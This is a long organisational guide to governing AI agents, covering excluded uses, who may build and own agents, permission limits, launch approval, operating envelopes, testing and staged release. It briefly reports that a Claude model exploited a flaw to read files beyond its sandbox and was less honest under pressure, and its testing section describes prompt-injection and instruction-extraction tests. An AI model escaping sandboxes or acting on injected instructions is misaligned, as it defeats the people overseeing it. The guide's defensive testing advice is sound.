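People also make mistakes, and an organisation that demands 30,000 clean trials from an agent has probably never tested its staff in the same way. To compare them fairly, it could give both the same several hundred past cases and have a reviewer mark the answers without knowing who produced them. This would reveal differences in common errors, but the sample would be too small to show which makes disastrous errors more often. Even if the average error rates are equal, the agent may be riskier, because fifty copies of it can all make the same mistake, which fifty clerks are unlikely to do.

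Excluding an agent can also cause harmful delays, as in the ransomware example. Anyone proposing to exclude a use should therefore state who will do the work instead and how long they will take. For example, an agent might be able to warn a hospital about a dangerous drug combination within a minute, while a pharmacist would not see the prescription until the next day. In that case, it may be better to let the agent send the warning but not change the prescription.

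Broad bans also forbid safe tasks. "No agents in healthcare" would rule out the meeting-room agent, and "no agents near operational technology" would rule out the system that only reads a generator's sensor data. A policy can avoid much of this problem by naming the action it forbids.

Staff may respond to a ban by using agents in secret, which leaves the organisation with the risk but without logs or an owner for the agent. This is a much stronger objection to bans on tasks such as drafting and summarising, which are hard to enforce, than to bans on operating a well-protected system. An employee can upload a client's file to a private agent at home, so a ban on summarising files may only move the work out of sight. But if a dam's control system accepts commands only from the control room, the employee cannot have a private agent open the gates.

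Models also improve, so an exclusion that was sensible last year may be unnecessary now. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its newest Mythos model was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. But progress is uneven. Anthropic described the earlier Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models in its system card, the safety report published with the model. An outside tester had also seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

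General results like these are a good reason to set a date for reviewing each exclusion. At that review, the organisation can test the newer model on the task itself, since these results do not show how a particular agent will behave with the organisation's own tools and data.

### Three forms of exclusion

The organisation can forbid a use absolutely, forbid agents to decide but let them draft, or forbid the use until it has stated evidence. These forms suit different cases:

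| Form | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Actions that could kill people, or cause other harm that no one could repair | May remain after the reason for it has gone |
| Ban on deciding but not drafting | Decisions about people that require judgement and an explanation | The draft may settle the decision in practice |
| Ban until stated evidence exists | Uses that the organisation could test realistically and stop quickly | Managers may accept weak evidence because they want the agent |

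An absolute ban should be narrow, since it allows no exceptions. It should also forbid the access that would make the action possible. For example:

> No agent may control, disable or override equipment that protects people from physical harm, or hold any account or connection that would let it do so. No manager may grant an exception, and only the board may change this clause.

"Absolute" here means that nobody can waive the rule for a particular project. The board can still change the policy, and should reconsider the rule every year or two.

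### Drafting without deciding: the OCBC case

The source-of-wealth memos at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, are an example of drafting without deciding. The bank needs these memos to guard against money laundering, and relationship managers used to read hundreds of pages of documents to write each one.

The tool that now drafts the memos also compares clients' claims with benchmarks such as typical salaries and company revenues. The manager refines the draft, and an internal team then assesses it. According to Bank of Singapore (2025), writing a memo now takes one hour instead of ten days. The bank also says the memos are more accurate but gives no error rates.

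Banning agents from this field entirely would have prevented that saving. The arrangement also keeps a person responsible for accepting or refusing a client and able to explain the decision. But the tool saves time largely because managers no longer read everything closely, which nobody could do with hundreds of pages in an hour. The weaknesses of human approval therefore matter even when the agent makes no decisions. If the draft leaves out a suspicious transfer, a manager who checks only what it contains will not notice.

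An organisation's use of AI can also shift from drafting towards deciding. OCBC (2026) announced a broader platform, HELIOS, in July, which collects, verifies and assesses information about prospective customers before a manager approaches them. The bank says it can now open a private banking account in 15 business days, about half the industry median. Managers and review teams remain accountable for judgement and decisions. But the platform will also help to generate leads, and software that influences which people a banker contacts may affect those who are not contacted, without anyone reviewing their cases.

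Published descriptions of the original tool also differ. IMDA says the tool's agents run only when a workflow triggers them, whereas OCBC says the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks". Both may be true if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then chooses its own subtasks. A policy should specify which of these behaviours it permits.

A clause for this kind of work might read:

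> An agent may collect information and draft reports to help someone decide whether to accept, refuse or report a client. It may not make the decision, recommend an outcome, rank clients or contact them about it. The person who decides must check the main findings against the original documents, look for relevant facts that the draft omits, and record reasons in their own words.

The ban on recommendations is stricter than OCBC's published arrangements. It makes the agent less useful, but also makes reviewers less likely to simply adopt the agent's conclusion.

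### Excluding a use until evidence exists

IMDA's OpenClaw case study recommends that organisations temporarily exclude the open-source version, in its current state, from mission-critical environments, including core production systems and systems that handle sensitive data. For individuals, it gives financial transactions as an example.

OpenClaw began as a hobby project and was released without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to it, including more than ten in the most severe category. By default, the agent can open any file available to the user who installed it, and it may accept instructions from anyone in a shared messaging channel. In February, a security firm found more than 800 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace.

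OpenClaw's developers have fixed many of the flaws, and other companies have released variants. IMDA writes of autonomous agents that "the aim is not to avoid them", and wants organisations to use them with limits and safeguards. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA, tells organisations to verify whether variants such as Nvidia's NemoClaw meet their security and performance requirements. This is sensible, but each organisation still has to decide what evidence is enough. "When the technology is mature" is too vague, because supporters can claim that it already is and opponents can always ask for more evidence. Dayos's excluded tier has a similar gap, since the company names safeguards that might change its mind but doesn't set a test they must pass.

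The invoice office might exclude changes to suppliers' bank details in this way. Such a change is not critical for most companies, but it is an obvious target for fraud. If a wrong change could misdirect £20,000 before anyone noticed, and the agent would save £10 of staff time per change, the formula 3L/b gives 6,000 clean trials. The office may see only fifty such changes a year, so most of the trials would have to be simulations. They would also not measure resistance to fraud, which needs a separate test. The clause could read:

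> No agent may change a supplier's bank details until four conditions are met. First, the agent must have handled 6,000 varied and realistic test requests without making a wrong change. Second, testers who did not build the agent must have spent ten working days trying to make it accept a false request, and have failed. Third, the banking system must hold payments to the new account for three working days, and staff must confirm the change with the supplier by telephone during that time. Fourth, the finance director must have reviewed the evidence and accepted the remaining risk in writing. The ban returns if the model, tools or permissions change, or if the agent makes a wrong change. We will review this clause by 1 December 2027. If nobody reviews it, the ban continues.

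The telephone call may use up most of the £10 saving. In that case the office has no reason to pay for 6,000 trials and can leave the change to a clerk.

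## Choosing who may build agents and who must supervise them

Once an organisation has decided what agents may and may not be used for, it must decide who may build them and who is responsible for them afterwards. The question of who may build them hardly arose when building an agent meant writing software, but a Microsoft product manager now describes Copilot Studio, the company's agent-building tool, as a way for "a non-technical person to spin up an agent quickly".

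### How staff build agents without writing code

Microsoft also offers a simpler tool, Agent Builder, inside its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An employee types a description, such as "answer questions about our travel policy", and Agent Builder sets up the agent. According to Microsoft, it also adds sources for the agent to consult, based on the description. The employee can try the agent in a chat window and share it with colleagues through a link. An agent that has to act in other systems needs Copilot Studio, where the builder picks ready-made connectors instead of programming the link to a mailbox or database. A simple agent takes an afternoon to build, according to Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026), an article from a consultancy that sells help with these tools.

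Writing code may no longer be the main obstacle to building agents. *The hurdle was git, not the AI* (Vonk, 2026) retells a customer story from Anthropic about ABC Legal, a US company that delivers legal documents. ABC Legal gave Claude to 1,100 employees, who began to automate their work with scheduled tasks on their own computers, so nobody could see everything that was running. The chief technology officer moved the automations to a central platform and asked a steering committee of fifteen people, none of them software developers, to build an agent each. All fifteen had something working within a week. They trained their own teams, and within a month the company had more than fifty agents, each with a name, an owner and one job.

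The fifteen had more trouble with the procedure that developers use to change shared code. A developer works on a separate copy and then opens a "pull request" to ask a colleague to check the changes before they take effect. Many of the committee had never heard of pull requests. Because this step puts a second person between the builder and the live system, an organisation that lets more staff build agents has to teach it or provide a simpler substitute. This account comes from the supplier, and the number of agents is weak evidence of how well they work.

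### Three models for authorising builders

An organisation can let anyone build, restrict building to trained staff, or leave it to a central team. These are judgements about how the models usually compare, not measurements:

| | Anyone may build | Trained builders only | Central team only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours or days | Days, once someone in the department has trained | Weeks or months if there is a queue |
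| **Local knowledge** | High, because builders automate their own work | High, if each department has a builder | Low, unless the department lends an expert |
| **Security** | Depends on what the tool prevents | Builders know the common mistakes | Consistent, though a team can repeat one mistake in every agent |
| **Upkeep** | Often lapses when the builder loses interest or leaves | Competes with the builder's main job | Reliable until the team runs out of time |

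People who do a job know its exceptions. An accounts clerk may know that one supplier lays out its credit notes like invoices, while a programmer might learn this only after the agent has paid a credit note. Allowing staff to build agents also gives them less reason to do so in secret.

The main objection is that an untrained builder can create a serious weakness without noticing. Microsoft (2026) lists ten mistakes it has seen in customers' agents and describes a help-desk agent that has more than half of them. A member of a support team connects the agent to an internal database to look up customer information, and turns off the sign-in requirement because only colleagues will use it. Nobody reviews the agent, and the security team gets no alert. Other mistakes on the list include storing passwords in the agent's settings and letting the model choose who receives an email. These mistakes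 are easy to make, though Microsoft has an interest in publicising them because it sells security software that looks for them.

Letting anyone build agents also produces duplicates. If two teams each build an agent that answers HR questions, staff don't know which one to trust. Tempo Software's chief technology officer thinks that trying to turn every worker into a builder wastes time and resources (Mousicos, 2026, *Not Everyone Needs To Be An AI Builder*).

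A central team avoids many of these problems, but the more agents it has to maintain, the less time it has to build new ones. Suppose three people each work 220 days a year, a new agent takes ten working days to build, and each finished agent needs one day of upkeep a month. With nothing to maintain, the team could build 66 agents in a year. Once it has 55 agents to maintain, upkeep takes all 660 of its working days, leaving no time to build more.

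The other models move this work into departments that may not have planned for it. At the same rate, an owner with five agents, the upper end of Digital NSW's suggested quota, would spend about a quarter of each month maintaining them. An organisation should therefore ask for an estimate of upkeep before it lets someone build an agent, and managers should count that time as part of the person's job.

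Letting only trained staff build agents is a reasonable default for agents that a whole department uses, but excessive for one that summarises a single person's notes. Most organisations will do better to set different rules on who may build each kind of agent.

### Microsoft's three zones

Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* combines the three models in this way:

- Zone 1, citizen development. Anyone may build agents for personal and team productivity from content they can already open. The agents can only read, and they stay private.
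- Zone 2, partnered development. Builders whom the IT department has approved make agents for other teams and departments. These agents can do much more, and they go through a review that IT manages.
- Zone 3, professional development. Professional developers build mission-critical agents for the whole organisation, with the strongest security controls and the organisation's usual procedures for developing software.

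Administrators can enforce much of this. Every Copilot Studio agent sits in an "environment", a container with its own rules on who may build there and which connectors agents may use. An employee without access to the zone 2 environment cannot build in it.

The boundary between the first two zones is unclear. Microsoft's description puts "team productivity agents" in zone 1, but its table of controls puts "team or department agents" in zone 2, where trained builders work with a coach. Zone 1 agents are also supposed to stay private, and it is hard to see how a team could use a private agent. An organisation that adopts the zones has to set the boundary itself. One option is to keep an agent in zone 1 only if it cannot change anything and everyone who uses it already has access to all its sources.

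Microsoft lets its employees build agents without review if the agents only consult existing documents. Builders can share more capable agents with up to ten people from their personal development environments. An agent needs reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI before it goes into the company-wide catalogue. Before a team starts building, the IT organisation also checks whether an existing agent would meet the need, which is an easy way to prevent duplicates.

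Limiting an agent to ten users restricts who can misuse it, but the number of users is a poor measure of the harm it could do. The invoice agent has one regular user, the clerk, and can spend £20,000 a day. Zone 1's restriction to read-only access is a better safeguard, because it excludes such an agent however few people use it. The organisation should therefore decide who may build an agent by its risk tier, with audience size as one factor in the score.

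### Rules at four universities

Four American universities have published different rules on who may build agents. The University of Wisconsin–Green Bay distinguishes simple agents from the rest. Its *Creating Agents with Microsoft Copilot Studio* allows any student or employee to build a simple agent and share it with the whole university. Builders must keep health records, grades, personal identifiers and confidential university information out of these agents.

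For agents that give official answers, UW-Green Bay's *Copilot Studio (Power Platform)* has the IT department build the agent and own the system. The department that asked for the agent supplies a subject expert, who owns the content, tests the answers before launch and monitors them afterwards. The expert provides local knowledge that IT would otherwise lack, but has to report each error through a support ticket and wait for the correction.

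James Madison University requires approval for every agent and its "specific parameters of use" before anyone deploys it. The person or group that deploys the agent is then responsible for testing it, protecting university data and responding to wrong answers. This prevents a builder from assuming that approval shifts responsibility to the approver. But if a group deploys an agent, each member may assume that someone else is checking it, so a policy that copies this rule should require the group to name one responsible person.

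The University of Miami's *Copilot Studio* guidelines, which cover a limited pilot, require staff to request access to the tool. Connecting an agent to a system of record, such as Epic for patient records or Workday for staff records, also needs IT support and explicit approval from Operations. Builders must update their agents at least every 180 days and document each one's purpose, owner and support contact. They share a monthly allowance, which was one million messages in November 2025, and one busy agent could use it up and stop all the others unless each agent had its own cap.

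Michigan State University's *Generative AI Platforms* allows an agent to use only data that both its creator and its users are already authorised to see. Anyone with the right Copilot licence may build lightweight agents that work with internal Microsoft 365 data. Departments can buy the full version, which connects to outside systems and can act by itself. A licence fee is a weak test of who should build a powerful agent, although the university's data rules apply to both versions.

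A company could combine these rules by allowing simple agents as freely as Green Bay does, requiring separate approval for core systems as Miami does, and applying Michigan State's data condition to all agents.

### The limit on an agent's permissions

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This applies to data as well as payments. Without the rule, a clerk who isn't allowed to see payroll data could configure an agent with access to it, then ask the agent what the managers earn. IMDA also wants the organisation to record each delegation of authority, and whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

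The rule sets only a maximum, and least privilege will usually require much less access. It limits little if an IT administrator authorises the agent, because some administrators can open almost everything. The agent's owner should therefore authorise its access, within the owner's own permissions, and the administrator should only implement that decision.

IMDA's rule compares the agent only with the person who authorises it, but other people may use the agent. Michigan State's condition covers them as well. When an agent acts for someone, its access should not exceed what the authoriser may do, what the user may do, or what the task requires.

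### How sharing an agent can expose data

Suppose an HR manager builds an agent to answer questions about leave and connects it to the personnel system with the manager's own account. Microsoft warns that such an agent uses the builder's credentials for everyone, so other people may see information or take actions that their own accounts don't allow. A junior colleague could use it to get the whole team's salaries. Security specialists call this privilege escalation, and CISA listed it among the risks of agents when it released the joint cyber guidance.

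An agent that uses its builder's account can also defeat a financial control. Many companies have one person enter a payment and another approve it. If the manager who approves payments builds an agent that uses their account and shares the agent with the clerks, a clerk could enter a payment and then have the agent approve it.

Administrators can instead make agents in Copilot Studio use the user's credentials rather than the builder's. By default, builders can choose either. If an administrator removes the option to use the builder's credentials, the change takes effect almost at once for every agent in the environment. Agents that run on a schedule then fail, because no user is present to sign in. An agent like the one in the invoice office would stop paying suppliers, so the administrator should first find out which agents run unattended and give each its own identity with narrow permissions.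 In July, Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026), a product roadmap entry, listed a feature in development that would stop builders from sharing agents that use the builder's credentials.

Uploaded files can expose information even if nobody shares an account. Microsoft cautions that when a builder uploads a file to Agent Builder, anyone with access to the agent can also access the information in the file. Restrictions on the original folder don't carry over to the uploaded copy. The exception is a file with a sensitivity label, a marking that can restrict who may extract the contents. People who lack that right cannot use the agent.

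Linking to a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, is safer because the agent checks each user's permissions. But builders can choose to share the linked files along with the agent. Microsoft notes that someone who is later removed from the agent can still open those files, so the builder has to remove that access separately in SharePoint.

An agent can also expose existing mistakes in access permissions. Braintree points out that if a company has accidentally opened a site containing salary data to all staff, an agent that searches the site will answer any employee's questions about salaries. Employees already had access to the data, but few would have found it. Before sharing an agent, its owner should therefore check who can open its sources, preferably by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking the agent for something that employee should not see.

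Applied without exceptions, the three limits would rule out some useful agents. Employees usually cannot open the personnel system, but an agent might reasonably tell them how much leave they have left. The safer design is a fixed tool that looks up only the balance of the person who is signed in. The model can then call the tool but cannot search the system. A clause could allow for this:

An agent's access may not exceed that of the person who authorises it. When an agent acts for a user, it may open or change only what that user could. An agent that runs unattended must use its own identity, not an employee's account. The person responsible for a system may approve an exception in writing, but only for a fixed set of requests, and the system itself must enforce that limit.

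### Duties after an agent goes live

PwC Singapore's division of responsibility, one of the case studies in IMDA's framework, shows how an organisation can share out the work. The firm built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. Users choose the sections they need, and the agents retrieve source material and write a draft from standard templates. Its roles correspond roughly to those in the invoice office:

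| Role | Main duties | PwC Singapore | Invoice office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Designs, tests and maintains the agent, and tells users what it can do | The AI Factory, an internal team that writes prompts, chooses models, configures tools and manages updates | T. Green, finance systems analyst |
| Owner | Confirms the need for the agent, answers for its conduct and arranges supervision | The "use case owner", who remains accountable for responsible use | R. Patel, accounts payable manager |
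| Approver | Allows or refuses a launch or a particular action | Subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it | Finance director for the launch, and a clerk for each payment over £1,000 |
| Security team | Sets baseline protections, advises on access and tests the agent's defences | The Technology Risk Management Team, which also advises on compliance | The company's IT security staff |
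| User | Stays within the permitted use, checks results and reports problems promptly | Subject specialists, who check accuracy, completeness and method | The clerk who handles mismatches |

PwC makes the AI Factory responsible for noticing when a model changes, which is sensible because users may see only that the drafts have become slightly worse. PwC also tells users to treat the output as a first draft that does not replace their professional judgement.

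The invoice office would need to settle who can refuse a launch. The case study does not cover this for PwC, although the firm's wider AI rules may. PwC's specialists review every draft, but nobody reads the invoice agent's payments below £1,000 before they go out. Patel therefore has to arrange another form of supervision, such as checking a sample of small payments each week.

A policy that refers only to "the security team" may also be too vague. Microsoft lists four kinds of administrator whose settings affect its Copilot agents: those for Microsoft 365, the Power Platform, search and Azure (its cloud service). The policy should say which of them confirms an agent's permissions, or each may assume that another has done it.

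Microsoft's identity system for agents uses the word "owner" differently. Microsoft defines an "owner" as a technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials, and a "sponsor" as the business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding when to retire it. In the invoice office, Patel would be the sponsor and Green might be the owner. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. A company that copies the names in the "owner" field into its register could therefore record the wrong people.

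According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors can switch an agent off but not on again. This suits most agents. Patel can stop the payments as soon as something looks wrong, but someone with technical knowledge has to be involved before they resume.

### Training and independence

Microsoft's list of ten mistakes would be a good syllabus for builders, who need to know whose account an agent uses, who can access it and where it can send messages. A practical test is more useful than a slideshow. The trainer could give each candidate a faulty help-desk agent and ask them to find the missing sign-in requirement, remove an unnecessary permission and stop the agent. Candidates who cannot do this within an hour are not ready to build an agent for a department.

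Owners and approvers need to understand the work the agent does. A software engineer can tell whether the invoice agent called the payment tool correctly, but may not notice that it paid a credit note. A reasonable test is whether the person could do the task without the agent. The Government of Canada considers keeping up the relevant skills necessary for meaningful oversight, and suggests that experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. A difference may mean that the agent needs correcting or that the staff need retraining.

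The builder should not approve the agent's launch, except in the lowest tier. Builders want their work to succeed, and someone who has misunderstood a procedure will probably test the agent against the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who works for the builder is hardly more independent. A small charity with one technical employee could ask a trustee to review the agent, or exchange reviews with another charity. The builder of a personal agent can also be its owner, but an agent that a department relies on needs an owner who manages the work it does.

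The same separation should apply while the agent is running. If Green could both change the agent's limits and approve payments, Green could raise the limit, make a payment and then restore the limit. Green should therefore be unable to approve payments, and the clerk should be unable to edit the agent.

### Deputies and departures

When an agent's owner is on holiday, someone else must be able to stop it. The Government of Canada wants each agent to have a named accountable role, a documented route for escalating problems, and a delegate for absences and transitions. The deputy needs working access as well as being listed in the register, so it is worth having L. Owen, the deputy in the invoice office, pause and restart the agent once with the administrator's help before Patel goes away.

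Agent Builder used to let only an agent's creator manage it, which made it difficult to give a deputy access. Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience* reports that the tool is moving to several owners with equal permissions. Because it does not distinguish a main owner, the organisation still has to record in its register who is accountable for the agent.

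Under Canada's rule, departments must pause, reassign or deactivate an agent when its owner leaves or changes role or department, unless another designated person has explicitly taken it over. The rule covers internal moves because a manager who transfers from finance to marketing, for example, may accidentally keep control of an invoice agent. Departments also need a way to pause any agent whose ownership is unclear.

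When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft's identity system automatically passes sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. The organisation can set up notifications to the people affected, but without them the transfer happens silently, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. A manager may then be accountable for an agent they have never heard of. Automatic transfer is useful as a temporary measure because it gives administrators someone to contact, but it does not meet Canada's condition that someone explicitly takes the agent over.

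Transferring an agent can expose data. When an administrator assigns a new owner to a shared agent in Microsoft 365, the new owner gets access to any files the previous owner uploaded. If the HR manager had uploaded salary records, someone would have to check that the new owner is allowed to see them. Deleting the agent avoids this but also permanently deletes the files, so the organisation should first save any records it has to keep.

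For its own employees, Microsoft deletes agents that belong to an individual when that person leaves. Teams keep theirs but must periodically confirm that each agent is still compliant and that someone is accountable for it. That distinction would suit most organisations. The policy could say:

When an owner changes role or leaves, the deputy becomes acting owner for up to ten working days. A permanent owner must accept the agent in writing within that time, after checking its purpose, permissions and files. If nobody accepts it, the administrator pauses it. Personal agents stop on the owner's last day in the role.

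Pausing the invoice agent means a clerk has to pay the invoices by hand, so Patel's manager has a good reason to find a successor before the ten days are up. If a pause would seriously disrupt the business, the organisation should choose a successor before the owner leaves.

### Who may build, own and approve in each tier

The organisation can now assign people to each risk tier. It can write one standing permitted use for personal agents that only read and draft from material their builder is already allowed to open, so that each one doesn't need a separate decision. Every other agent needs a deployment approver, who applies the review for its tier. The last column applies only to actions that the policy reserves for a person.

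| Risk tier | Who may build | Who owns the agent | Who approves its launch | Who approves reserved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any employee who has completed basic training | The builder, or the team's manager if others depend on it | Nobody individually if the standing permitted use covers it; otherwise the builder's manager | The user for whom the agent is acting |
| Medium | Employees who have passed the practical test, with a coach from IT | The manager of the work that the agent does | A trained reviewer outside the builder's team, with security staff for any new connection | Someone who can do the task unaided and has authority over it |
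| High | Professional developers or systems staff, working with an expert in the task | A manager with authority to stop the process, and a trained deputy | A director who can accept the possible loss and did not build the agent, after a security review | A named person who can do the task unaided, has authority over it and cannot edit the agent |

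## Approving an agent before it goes live

Once an organisation has decided who may build, own and approve agents, it needs a procedure for approving each launch. Without one, an agent may be approved just because a manager saw a demonstration and liked it. Each step of a sound procedure requires evidence and gives someone the power to refuse approval.

### Seven steps to a launch

| Step | Evidence | Who can refuse |
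|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A short description of the task, data, tools and expected benefit, with a named owner | The owner's manager |
| 2. Tier check | The risk tier and the reasons for it | A reviewer who did not build the agent |
| 3. Specialist review | Written findings on security, privacy and law | Each specialist within their own field, and the owner of any system the agent would use |
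| 4. Testing | Test cases, results, failures and the exact version tested | The tester, if the agent fails a required test |
| 5. Acceptance of remaining risk | A signed statement of what could still go wrong and how much the organisation could lose | The deployment approver |
| 6. Limited release | Logs and error counts from a few users or cases | The agent's owner, who can halt the release |
| 7. Review date | A date in the register, and access that expires with it | The deployment approver, who can let the approval lapse |

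The fifth step is easy to skip because an agent that has passed its tests can already look approved. Cuneo and colleagues treat three conditions as separate: evidence that the technical controls work, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. In their fictional example, a bank has reliable payment services but has not yet tested them with its new assistant, so it authorises staff to build and evaluate the assistant but not to launch it.

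A refusal should tell the builder what to change. Under Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)*, reviewers who turn down a system record the specific reason and the remedy, and the applicant can then resubmit it. Some specialists can only advise: according to the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance page, information security staff review each agent's use and data access and may recommend against using it. A policy that limits specialists to advice has to name the person who decides when a department disagrees with them.

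Reviewers can also approve an agent with less autonomy than its builder wanted. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from ExxonMobil that assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Capability sets the upper limit, and reviewers choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. At the lowest of the five levels, a person starts every task. If even that is too risky, the application needs a redesign. ExxonMobil applied the procedure to its own data engineering agent and deliberately held it below the level it was capable of.

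### Light and heavy routes

The University of St. Thomas assigns an approval level and a governance path to each of its four tiers:

| Tier | What the AI can do | Human approval level | Governance path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Answer questions and generate content, with no authority to act in other systems | 0–1: read only, recommendations | Light governance |
| 2. Assisted enterprise | Make recommendations inside university platforms, with limited automation and a human in the loop | 1–2: recommendations, human approval required | Information access governance |
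| 3. Agentic operational | Run workflows and use tools, possibly including files, browsers and code | 2–3: human approval required, limited autonomous actions | Action governance |
| 4. Autonomous institutional | Coordinate work across several systems and make or trigger operational decisions, with little or no human intervention | 4: autonomous actions | Action governance and executive review |

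The numbers are easy to misread, because a higher "human approval level" means that people approve less. But the paths are well chosen. In the second tier, reviewers concentrate on what the AI can see, and in the third, they concentrate on what it can do. Executives spend time only on the fourth.

The tiers depend mostly on an agent's capabilities and reach, so an agent that books rooms and one that pays suppliers could both be in the third tier, which doesn't require executive review. An organisation that adopts the scheme should also require executive review of any agent that could cause a large loss within a single system.

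At Stanford University, someone who wants to launch a low- or moderate-risk agent completes a checklist, certifies that the answers are accurate and can then deploy it immediately. High-risk agents, and those from suppliers whose AI tools Stanford has not approved, also need an assessment by the university's privacy and security offices. Stanford describes the framework as neither a policy nor a mandate, but staff who certify inaccurately may face discipline.

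This route is weak because the person who classifies the agent also benefits from a low classification. Even an agent that deals with the public can launch this way if it is rated moderate risk. An organisation could keep most of the speed by, for example, having the form reject any agent with a payment tool and auditing one in ten certifications. The University of Missouri System avoids the problem by requiring institutional approval for all agentic features, but this delays approval of harmless agents.

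### The operating envelope

An approver can accept a risk sensibly only if they know exactly what the agent may do. The operating envelope, the full set of conditions that Cuneo and colleagues propose for each agent, records this, including which actions need approval and when the agent must pass a case to a person. They summarise each envelope with one of five levels of authorised independence:

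- Level 0, assist. The agent finds, summarises or presents information.
- Level 1, recommend. It recommends an action, and a person decides and carries it out.
- Level 2, act with approval. It carries out consequential actions outside its own workings, but a person approves each one.
- Level 3, bounded autonomous. It carries out a defined class of such actions without individual approval.
- Level 4, high-authority autonomous. It coordinates broader tasks under supervision, still within limits.

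The envelope takes precedence over the level, and one agent can have different levels for different actions. Cuneo and colleagues stress that the levels do not measure maturity or risk. An agent at level 1 may be as independent as its task requires.

Suppose a credit control team wants an agent to remind business customers about overdue invoices. A fixed program could send reminders on set dates, but the team also wants the software to read replies and hold off when a customer disputes a bill or promises to pay. The agent's scores put it in the medium tier, and it moves up to high because customers write some of the material it acts on. The finance director therefore has to approve this envelope:

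| Element | Envelope for the reminder agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read invoices and replies, choose one of three approved templates, send it, or put a reminder on hold for up to 14 days |
| Prohibited actions | Change an invoice or contact detail, offer a discount, threaten legal action, or write its own text to a customer |
| Accounts | Business customers with invoices 7 to 60 days overdue, except those on the team's "do not contact" list |
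| Data | The invoice ledger (read only), payment records and replies to reminders, for one customer at a time |
| Limits | One reminder per invoice per week and three in total; 50 emails a day. The mail system takes the address, amount and invoice number from the ledger |
| Approvals | A clerk approves every third reminder and any reminder about more than £10,000 |
| Escalation | A clerk receives every reply that mentions a dispute, hardship or insolvency, or that the agent cannot classify. The agent stops if the payment records are more than a day old |
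| Duration | 1 February to 31 July 2027, when its credentials expire |
| Revocation | The owner, the deputy or any credit control clerk can stop it immediately. Only the owner and an administrator together can restart it |
| Independence | Level 3 for ordinary first and second reminders, level 2 for those a clerk must approve |

The templates prevent an attacker from using the agent to send their own messages. But a customer who wants to avoid paying could still write a reply that tricks the agent into holding the reminder, so a hold lasts only 14 days, and a clerk should check the list of holds each week.

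### What to test

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and copes with errors and unusual cases. Testers should also attack the agent and check the controls around it. For the reminder agent, they might include these tests:

| What to test | Sample test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
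| Task accuracy | 300 varied past cases, including paid, part-paid and disputed invoices | No reminder for a paid or disputed invoice |
| Obedience to policy | A customer asks for a discount | The agent passes the request to a clerk |
| Tool use | The connection fails just after an email goes out | The agent checks whether the email went before trying again |
| Hostile input | A reply contains hidden instructions to put all customers on hold | No other customer's reminder changes |
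| Approval gate | A clerk approves a third reminder, then the amount in the ledger changes | The mail system requires a new approval |
| Stop control | A tester stops the agent halfway through a batch of 50 emails | Nothing more goes out, including emails already in the queue |

By the rule of three, if an agent handles 300 independent and representative cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. But an agent that handles 299 of the 300 correctly scores 99.7% even if its one error is to send a customer's invoice to a competitor. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want every critical case to pass, whatever the overall score.

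Testers also need to examine the steps an agent takes. IMDA describes an experiment by Google and three Singapore agencies in which an agent operated a computer to help people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or assumed it had to include all the information it had. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form could have missed these unnecessary details.

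Access tests should use several accounts and more than one question. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, with seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Testers signed in to a restricted account and gradually moved their questions towards subjects it was not cleared to see. For example, a user cleared only for property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those an authorised user received. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them.

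Organisations need to rehearse using the stop control under realistic conditions. Before an agent starts work, Stanford requires a tested "kill switch", a control that halts the agent immediately. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets a target of less than one second for a manual stop, and the Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* recommends quarterly tests. Even a fast stop does not necessarily halt messages the model has already handed to the mail system.

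### Releasing the agent in stages

Even good tests miss some conditions of real work, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually, and reducing them after failures. The finance director could approve the reminder agent's envelope as a maximum and release the agent in stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
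|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, at least 2 weeks | Lists the reminders it would send, while clerks send them as before | A reviewer finds at least 196 of 200 choices correct, with no reminder for a paid invoice | The agent opens data outside its envelope, so the owner stops it |
| Drafting, at least 4 weeks | Prepares reminders, and a clerk approves each one | 300 drafts in a row without a serious error | One serious error |
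| Limited action, at least 8 weeks | Sends first reminders to 50 customers, for invoices under £1,000 | No serious error, complete logs and a successful stop test | One serious error, or two minor ones in a week |
| Full envelope | Does everything the envelope permits | None | The same as for limited action |

A "serious error" here means contacting the wrong customer, chasing a paid or disputed invoice, or exceeding the envelope.

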